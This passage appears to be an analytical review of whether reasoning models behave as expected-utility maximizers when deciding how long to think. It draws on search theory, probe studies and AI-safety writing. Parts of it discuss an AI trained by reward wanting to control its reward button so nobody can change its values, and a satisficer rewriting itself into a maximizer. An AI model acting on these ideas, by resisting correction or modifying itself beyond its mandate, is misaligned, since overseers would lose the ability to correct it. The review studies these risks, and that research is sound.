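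A second experiment measured forecasts separately from choices. It offered each model nine work contracts, one at a time. Success earned a dollar and failure lost a dollar, and the model had a 50 percent chance of being able to complete each contract. All models remained overconfident, even after repeated failures, but their decisions to accept or decline were roughly consistent with maximizing expected utility, given the probabilities they stated. The error was in the forecasts, which the models did weigh against the stakes. This is evidence against value-blind choice in general, but Barkan and colleagues had turned reasoning off, and the models were deciding whether to start a task, not when to stop thinking about it.

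In a third experiment, models repaired software and gave a new forecast after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would eventually fail. The newest models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, so newer models may differ. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found a larger error after agents had finished. Gemini estimated its success rate at 77 percent, but the actual rate was 22 percent.

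Overconfidence doesn't always lead to overthinking, because the value of continuing depends on how much better the model expects its final answer to be than its present one. In the terms of Zhou and colleagues, this value is the verdict minus the commitment, minus a penalty for the tokens used. Suppose a model gives its present answer a 90 percent chance of being correct and its final answer 95 percent, when the true chances are 60 and 80 percent. It expects a gain of 5 points where 20 are available, and may stop too soon. In a software task that produces nothing usable until the end, the present answer is worth almost nothing, so a model that overestimates its chance of success works too long.

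Poor forecasts of effort can also cause a deviation. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) asked coding agents to predict their token use before they started, and they systematically guessed too low. Such underestimates make continuing look more worthwhile than it is. *BAGEN* (2026) has a prompt that asks an agent, midway through a task, to forecast whether it can finish within its budget and to give a range for the tokens it still needs.

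Training can improve these forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a Qwen agent for stating accurate probabilities of success at every step. On simulated household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. In recorded runs from three environments, training also raised how often a step from a successful attempt got higher confidence than a step from a failed one, from near chance (0.5) to between 0.68 and 0.85.

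A simple formula based only on the step number and output length scored 0.79 to 0.86, and matched or beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. The trained confidence still carried some signal after Hathidara controlled for those two quantities (0.63 to 0.81). But on the household tasks, the agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. It could therefore use its confidence to skip a hopeless task, but not to decide when to abandon one attempt and start another.

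### Reading the activations

An evaluator can also look for a forecast in a model's activations, the numbers its network computes for each token. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some quantity from the activations.

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) predicted the length of a trace this way before the model had generated any of it. Changing the activations along a certain direction changed the length, possibly by altering the closing tag's score. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), however, found that activations generally contain little information about later reasoning steps, and that on some tasks the size of the input largely determines the length of the trace, so a probe may only be measuring input size.

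Other probes recover how much text the model has generated. *LARFT* (2026) found a running count of length from the second layer of the network onward. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) recovered how far through its trace a model was, though less reliably on long traces. A value-based policy instead needs an estimate of the gain that further tokens would bring.

Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that the trace contains information about when to stop. Their controller read only the text, yet it cut a 7B DeepSeek model's output by 47 percent on average over four benchmarks and raised accuracy from 53.3 to 59.0 percent. With a 32B model that was not used in its training, it cut output by 46 percent and accuracy stayed at about 62 percent. The controller also prompted the models to write more concisely, so earlier stopping accounts for only part of the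 reduction. And because a separate network read the trace, the reasoning model may not extract the same information.

A probe fitted to measured gains can show that the model's activations contain information about those gains, but not that the model uses it. The evaluator has to change the relevant activations and see whether the closing tag's probability changes to test that. If a linear probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a nonlinear form.

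### From a first measurement to a verdict

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives a reasoning model many easy and many hard questions. A right answer earns one point, and every thousand tokens used subtracts 0.01. The model averages 4,000 tokens on easy questions. A stopping rule fitted on other questions would stop at 1,000, which would save 0.03 points in tokens and lose 0.004 points through a 0.4 percentage point drop in accuracy. The model therefore scores at least 0.03 − 0.004 = 0.026 points per easy question below what it could.

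The evaluator first raises the stated penalty for computation tenfold, then raises the reward for right answers tenfold, and trace lengths barely change. Neither a wrong forecast nor missing information about the trace can fully explain this, because a model that compared even a bad forecast with the stated penalty would have changed how long it reasoned.

The model may still have learned a fixed penalty per token in training, so the evaluator checks whether one penalty could explain where it stops on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, the last 3,000 tokens add 0.004 points, which is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.0013 points per thousand tokens. On hard questions, making the model continue for another thousand tokens adds 0.03 points, so stopping makes sense only if the penalty is above 0.03. No single penalty fits both. The model also seems able to tell the two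 groups apart, since it already writes longer traces for hard questions and a linear probe predicts the measured gains fairly well.

The two-step test is evidence against a one-step horizon as the cause of the early stops on hard questions. The model completes both calculations as often as it completes the single one, whereas a policy that looked only one step ahead would have stopped. The model may still be completing both out of habit, without looking ahead.

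The model generates 900 tokens before guessing a coin toss, regardless of the price per token. When the evaluator inserts 2,000 tokens of neutral text into its traces, the model stops reasoning 1,200 tokens sooner, even though truncation probes show that further reasoning would help as much as before. The best-supported explanation is that the model stops according to the type of question and the length of the trace, regardless of the value of further computation.

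How the model came to deviate is still unknown. Its wrong answers are 25 percent longer than its right answers to the same question, as GRPO's formula would predict, but a model that stops whenever it finds a convincing answer would show the same difference. Training also didn't penalize tokens, so the length could be due to chance or habit. Deciding between these explanations would require training copies of the model with and without GRPO's division by length, and with and without a token penalty. The model's forecasts may also be wrong, but the evaluator can't see how they affect stopping until the model starts to use them.

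## What deviations imply about maximization

In the hypothetical case above, the model stopped according to the type of question and the length of its trace. This counts against calling it a maximizer only if a maximizer would have stopped differently. In the 1960s and 1970s, economists worked out how a maximizer would behave in a simple kind of search, and its behavior looks a lot like settling for good enough.

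### Why a maximizer settles

George Stigler asked in 1961 how many sellers a buyer should ask for a price when asking takes time. In 1970, John McCall studied job seekers who decide after each offer whether to look further. Suppose every offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and each look costs $c$. If the best offer so far is worth $z$, another look helps only when it turns up something better, so its average gain is

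$$\int_z^1 (x - z)\,dx = \frac{(1-z)^2}{2}.$$

The agent should stop once this gain is no larger than $c$. It therefore takes the first offer worth at least

$$z^* = 1 - \sqrt{2c}.$$

At a cost of 0.02 per look, the threshold is 0.8. The agent looks five times on average and accepts an offer worth 0.9 on average, for a net value of 0.8. If it fixed the number of looks in advance, as Stigler's buyers do, its best net value would be 0.737, from six looks.

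This agent accepts an offer of 0.82 even though it knows an offer of 0.95 would eventually arrive. Stopping early is therefore not evidence against maximizing. A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level of 0.8 would accept and reject the same offers until the cost or the stakes changed.

| Cost per look | Maximizer's threshold | Maximizer's net value | Satisficer's threshold | Satisficer's net value |
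|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.717 | 0.80 | 0.700 |

Raising the stakes makes the maximizer more selective and the satisficer less selective. If every offer becomes worth twice as much and a look still costs 0.02, the maximizer accepts only the top 14 percent of offers instead of the top 20 percent. The satisficer, which still accepts any offer worth at least 0.8, now accepts the top 60 percent.

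The two agents can be hard to tell apart by their scores. At a cost of 0.04, they accept the same offer in 71 percent of searches, because the first offer above 0.72 is usually above 0.8 as well. The satisficer scores only 0.017 lower per search on average. An evaluator would learn more from individual choices, such as whether the agent turns down an offer of 0.75.

Reasoning models did badly on a version of this test. In exams that Fan and colleagues set, the number of points a question carried had almost no effect on how many tokens the models used on it. The order of the questions explained the models' effort better than any aspiration level would, so this result doesn't make them satisficers.

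### Aspiration levels that adapt

In 1955 Herbert Simon suggested that a person's aspiration level rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A satisficer whose aspiration level adjusts this way can pass some tests meant to identify maximizers.

Suppose the satisficer raises its level slightly after any search that takes five looks or fewer, and lowers it by the same amount after any longer search. Its level settles near 0.87, where half of its searches take more than five looks. If all offers become worth half as much, its level drops to about 0.44. The maximizer's threshold also drops, from 0.8 to 0.36, so this change doesn't distinguish the two. But if only the cost of a look changes, the satisficer's level stays at 0.87, because the cost doesn't affect how many looks it needs.

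A satisficer might instead adjust its aspiration level according to its net results. With enough practice at one cost, it could reach the maximizer's threshold and then behave the same way. The two would still differ in the first few searches after someone announces a new cost, because a maximizer that understands the announcement adjusts at once, while the satisficer has to learn from new results. An evaluator of a reasoning model should therefore state a cost that was absent from training and look at the model's first responses to it.

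A maximizer's threshold can also fall during a search if examining some options reduces its payoff more than examining others, a case Martin Weitzman analyzed in 1979. Suppose examining either of two options reduces the payoff by 0.02, examining a third reduces it by 0.08, and each option is again equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. While either of the first two remains unexamined, the agent should continue unless it has already found an option worth at least 0.8. When only the third remains, 0.6 is enough to stop. If the first option is worth 0.7 and the second 0.3, the agent should examine both, then stop and go back to the first. The threshold fell because only the third option was left to examine, but an observer might think the agent had lowered its standards out of disappointment.

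### What unequal gains rule out

If a model's last tokens raise its score more on some questions than on others, the model isn't maximizing its total score minus a fixed penalty per token. This follows as long as the measurements are accurate and the model had enough information to predict the difference.

It is also narrow. Someone could reply that the model places more value on the questions where its last tokens gain less, so the gains are equal when weighted by those values. This is the old objection that the theory fits anything, but an evaluator can test it here by reordering the questions, because the model's values should stay with the questions when their order changes. In the exams, effort largely followed position, so the reply would require the model to value questions according to where they appear on the page.

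A better defence is that a limited program may be the best one for its machine even if its gains are unequal, because equalizing them could take more computation than it saves. The 20-question exams count against this, since every model would have scored higher with a simple equal split of its tokens across the questions.

An agent can steadily pursue a goal in the world even if its gains from extra computation are unequal. An agent that books freight might find the best carrier 95 percent of the time, whether it thinks for 2,000 tokens or 8,000. If it always uses 8,000, it fails any reasonable test of halting, but it books the same carriers. Weak chess players also think too long on some moves even though they are trying to win.

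Wasting tokens this way harms the goal only if the agent could have used them to advance it elsewhere. A failure with a shared budget is therefore more informative than a failure on a single question. In the exams, the agent earned points by using tokens, so ignoring the points is evidence that it was not strongly pursuing the goal in the prompt.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

An evaluator who sees a model stop at the wrong point may want to know whether it has an unusual goal or just pursues an ordinary one badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't show which is true. They describe an agent using a reward function $R$, which represents its goal, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and limits.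 An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and must infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. These three pairs, for example, all behave identically:

- A planner that always produces this policy, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else.
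- A planner that always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else.

The first agent has no goals, the second is a perfect maximizer, and the third acts against its own goals at every step. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent does in every situation.

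The observer might try to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A program that starts from the policy needs only a few more instructions to generate any of the three odd pairs, so in any reasonable programming language they are about as simple as a pair can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little to the program's length. A sensible account of an agent is therefore about as simple as one in which it wants the opposite and always chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that sensible accounts are more complex than the odd ones because they have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

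The observer needs an assumption about what the agent wants or how it plans. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and they often agree about who is behaving irrationally because they mostly make the same ones. The tests for the six causes of a deviation also depend on such assumptions. For example, an evaluator who concludes that a model overestimates the benefit of further thought has assumed that the model is trying to answer correctly.

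Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether resource-rational analysis could supply the missing assumptions, since human biases might be the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. They expect such an analysis to be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that human goals are not the same as evolution's. The practical difficulty is smaller for a language model, because its developer has records of the training problems and the reward. But the objection still applies, since a model's goals may differ from the reward it was trained on.

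An evaluator can also look inside a network, which the proof doesn't consider. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined a language model that moved through a grid towards a goal. It compared the model's moves with the best possible ones and used probes to decode the model's internal map. The map was coarse but roughly preserved the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. If such a map puts the goal in the wrong place and the agent heads there, a mistaken belief explains the wrong turn better than a different goal does. The evaluator still has to assume that the map guides the moves, because decoding the map isn't enough to prove it.

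### Deviations that training can remove

A failed test shows how a model behaves at one stage of its development. If the deviation lowers the training reward, further training may remove it. Qwen3-4B loses about 0.014 points per question compared with the version trained to stop earlier, which is small but large enough to learn from. With accuracy near 95 percent, a difference of that size would equal two standard errors after about 1,900 attempts by each version, and training runs can include far more attempts than that.

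Training puts no pressure on a model to drop a deviation that it doesn't penalize. A model that was never penalized for using tokens can go on wasting them however long its developer trains it. A halting rule that ignores the token penalty, like Salla and Stepputtis's convergence detector, can also earn almost as much reward as one trained to account for it, so there is little pressure to replace it.

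Hu and colleagues take the switch between strategies in their puzzles as evidence that efficient use of computation can emerge even when training doesn't reward it. Their best statistical model, which uses the number of possible variable pairs and the number of observations, predicts the choice of strategy only modestly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16 (1 would be a perfect fit). The switch shows some sensitivity to the structure of a puzzle, but not that a model will stop wasting tokens when it has no reason to stop.

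Anyone who argues that future systems will be close to maximizers has to identify a reward that penalizes the error in question, not just say that training removes errors. Those who find today's errors reassuring have to explain why developers won't add such a reward, even though they pay for the tokens.

### Costly thought as a limit

One reason for optimism about the risk from strong maximizers is that thinking always uses resources. In the search example, an agent that loses 0.02 per look stops when it finds an offer in the top fifth rather than holding out for the top thousandth. If the most dangerous plans are extreme ones that only a very long search would find, ordinary penalties for searching might keep an agent from ever reaching them.

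The limit depends, however, on the penalty for each look. If the penalty is a hundred times smaller, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.98 and the average search from 5 looks to 50. Making everything at stake a hundred times more valuable has the same effect, so a penalty that restrains an agent on a minor errand may not restrain it on a task it values highly.

How far the limit moves depends on the distribution of offers. No offer in this example is worth more than 1, so the longer search gains less than 0.2. If offers are instead unbounded, and the chance of one above $x$ is $1/x^2$ for any $x$ of at least 1, then another look improves on an offer of $z$ by $1/z$ on average, and the best threshold is $1/c$. At a cost of 0.02 per look, the agent waits for an offer of at least 50, which takes 2,500 looks on average. At a hundredth of that cost, the threshold rises to 5,000 and the average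 search to 25 million looks.

So the disagreement is partly about how much better the best plans are than good ones. The difference is probably negligible for sorting a list of files, but it could be enormous for making money or gaining influence. If it is, falling computing prices would quickly weaken the restraint.

Both sides of this argument assume an agent that responds to the price of computation. If a model's halting doesn't depend on that price, the model won't on its own adjust how hard it searches when computation becomes more expensive or cheaper. Its users will respond, though. They can raise the effort level or run the same task many times, so their budgets provide much of the restraint.

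### Habits and goals

Another reason for optimism is Turner's (2022) argument, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that systems trained by reward don't usually end up seeking reward, although many people expect them to. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The AI may later discover what the button does, but training has never strengthened any thoughts about the button, so the AI has no particular motive to press it.

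Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that seeks red objects will score as well as one that seeks reward.

On this view, a trained policy is largely a set of habits, and the evidence on halting fits that description fairly well. A model might check its answer after writing "wait" because such checks often came before right answers in training. If so, it would check a trivial sum as readily as a difficult proof. Turner's argument covers policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO.

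Turner makes an exception for algorithms that are guaranteed to find the policy with the highest reward, but the guarantee holds only under conditions he considers unrealistic outside small problems, such as trying every action. He also notes that he had not analyzed systems that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. By then, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, so it may have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen from the start.

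Even where the argument holds, it gives limited reassurance. The AI in the example doesn't seek reward, but it does try to put trash away, and it might do that with great skill. In a footnote, Turner quotes Quintin Pope as saying that such an AI would probably want to control the button anyway, so that nobody could change its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Habits can together form a goal, and an agent with a goal may have reason to resist interference even if that goal isn't reward.

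An evaluator could test whether a model is pursuing a result by blocking its usual route to that result. A model with only a habit should repeat the blocked step or give up. A model that finds a different route to the same result is better described as pursuing it, even if it wastes tokens on the way.

### Satisficers that build maximizers

Some critics doubt that a satisficer, an agent that settles for a good enough outcome, is safe for that reason alone. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer that aims for an expected nine paperclips and can rewrite its own program. A paperclip maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected number of paperclips, so having one around should lead to at least as many paperclips as having a satisficer would. If a plan for reaching nine is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the satisficer's easiest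 way to reach nine may be to become a maximizer and leave the planning to its new self.

A reader of the post supplied an example, which Armstrong then added a reference to. In a game show, an agent tosses a coin. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and then 10 if it refuses the 9. A satisficer with a level of 9 knows that it would accept the first prize, so before the toss it expects

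$$\tfrac12 \cdot 8 + \tfrac12 \cdot 9 = 8.5,$$

which is below its level. A maximizer would refuse the first prize and expects 9. The satisficer can reach its level only by turning itself into a maximizer before the toss.

One objection from readers was that an agent that can already reach its level has no need to change, but Armstrong's satisficer also has no reason to avoid changing, because it is indifferent between all actions that are good enough. Another was that an agent that can commit to a whole strategy before the toss would refuse the 9 without rewriting anything, but in this game that already makes it behave like a maximizer.

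A stronger objection concerns what "enough" means. If the agent places no value on a tenth paperclip, both strategies have an expected value of 8.5, and it gains nothing by changing. Armstrong's satisficer instead cares about the expected number of paperclips, without a cap. As one reader noted, it would even be content with a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, since the expected number is 10.

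*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proposes agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, so overshooting is as much a failure as falling short. In the game show, an agent with a target of 8.5 could accept the first prize. It would have a reason not to become a maximizer, because a maximizer's expected value of 9 would overshoot the target.

An agent that tries to limit its thinking could be either less or more likely to build a maximizer. Building one takes thought, which may not be worth the effort for nine paperclips. But such an agent would also be drawn to a helper that does the thinking with someone else's resources. Tests with single questions and exams can't show which effect is stronger, because the models in them had no other agent to build or employ.

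### How much of its ability a model uses

Researchers have also tried to measure the pursuit of goals directly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

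where $R_\pi$ is the score the model achieves, $R_{\text{random}}$ the score from random actions, and $R_{\text{able}}$ the score it would achieve if it used its abilities fully. A weak model can therefore be fully goal-directed if it does its best.

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and a model could measure the blocks any number of times, with random errors of about 10 percent. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair averages 17.5. If a model can measure well enough to reach 17 but reaches only 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because 16 is halfway between the random average and 17. Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure with a separate task, in which it only had to estimate one block's height.

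Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and built a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short on the tasks that required measuring. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", though still far below what its abilities allowed.

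Even an agent that follows the VOC rule might measure less in the larger task, because exact heights matter there only if they could change which blocks it chooses. The poor towers are better evidence of a mistake, because they show that the models stopped measuring before they had enough information to choose well. Measuring had no stated penalty, although the models may have learned in training to keep their responses short. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a background goal could conflict with precise stacking, and their score measures only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

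The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each model, though all the tasks involved blocks. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, and the eight models they tested in spring 2025 are now well behind the frontier. The result is evidence that those eight models pursued a stated goal with less than their full ability, but it is weak evidence about later models, since developers could use the same score as a training target.

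### Inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They give a model the same question many times and divide its error into two parts. Bias is the error of its average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

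$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

The scale runs from 0, where a model that gets a question wrong always gets it wrong in the same way, to 1, where all of its error is inconsistent.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Error-incoherence rose with the average length of the reasoning. Questions that took longer were also harder, which could explain the rise, so they split the responses to each science question at the median length. The longer half was considerably more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter half.

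A model whose reasoning has gone wrong may produce both a long trace and an unpredictable answer, so a link between the two doesn't show that longer thinking makes a model incoherent. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. Cutting traces short might therefore save tokens without making the answers more consistent.

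Averaging several answers had a clearer effect. With o4-mini on the science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. Suppose, for example, that a model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, so its error-incoherence is 0.8. Averaging eight answers lowers the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence to one third, so most of the remaining error is systematic. An operator who can average many attempts would thus get more accurate and more consistent answers from a mostly inconsistent system. Averaging is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually can't go back and try again.

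Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their error-incoherence tended to stay the same or rise. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems' failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly specified rewards, which they fear could become the main source of error as models improve.

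Other researchers dispute how much this implies about risk. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost completely incoherent, even though its total error is so small that it could pursue a goal very effectively. By the same measure, a rock is perfectly coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* adds that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single number combines failures with different causes and remedies.

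An agent that maximizes can also give inconsistent answers. In the example from Vul and colleagues, deciding from a single sample can be the best policy when time is short, even though an agent that does this will often give different answers to the same question. The measure also tracks results rather than aims. For the software repairs, Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests each attempt passed, so two attempts that fix different halves of the same bug add to the variance even though both had the same aim. In an argument about what a system would do with more power, that shared aim matters more than the difference in results.
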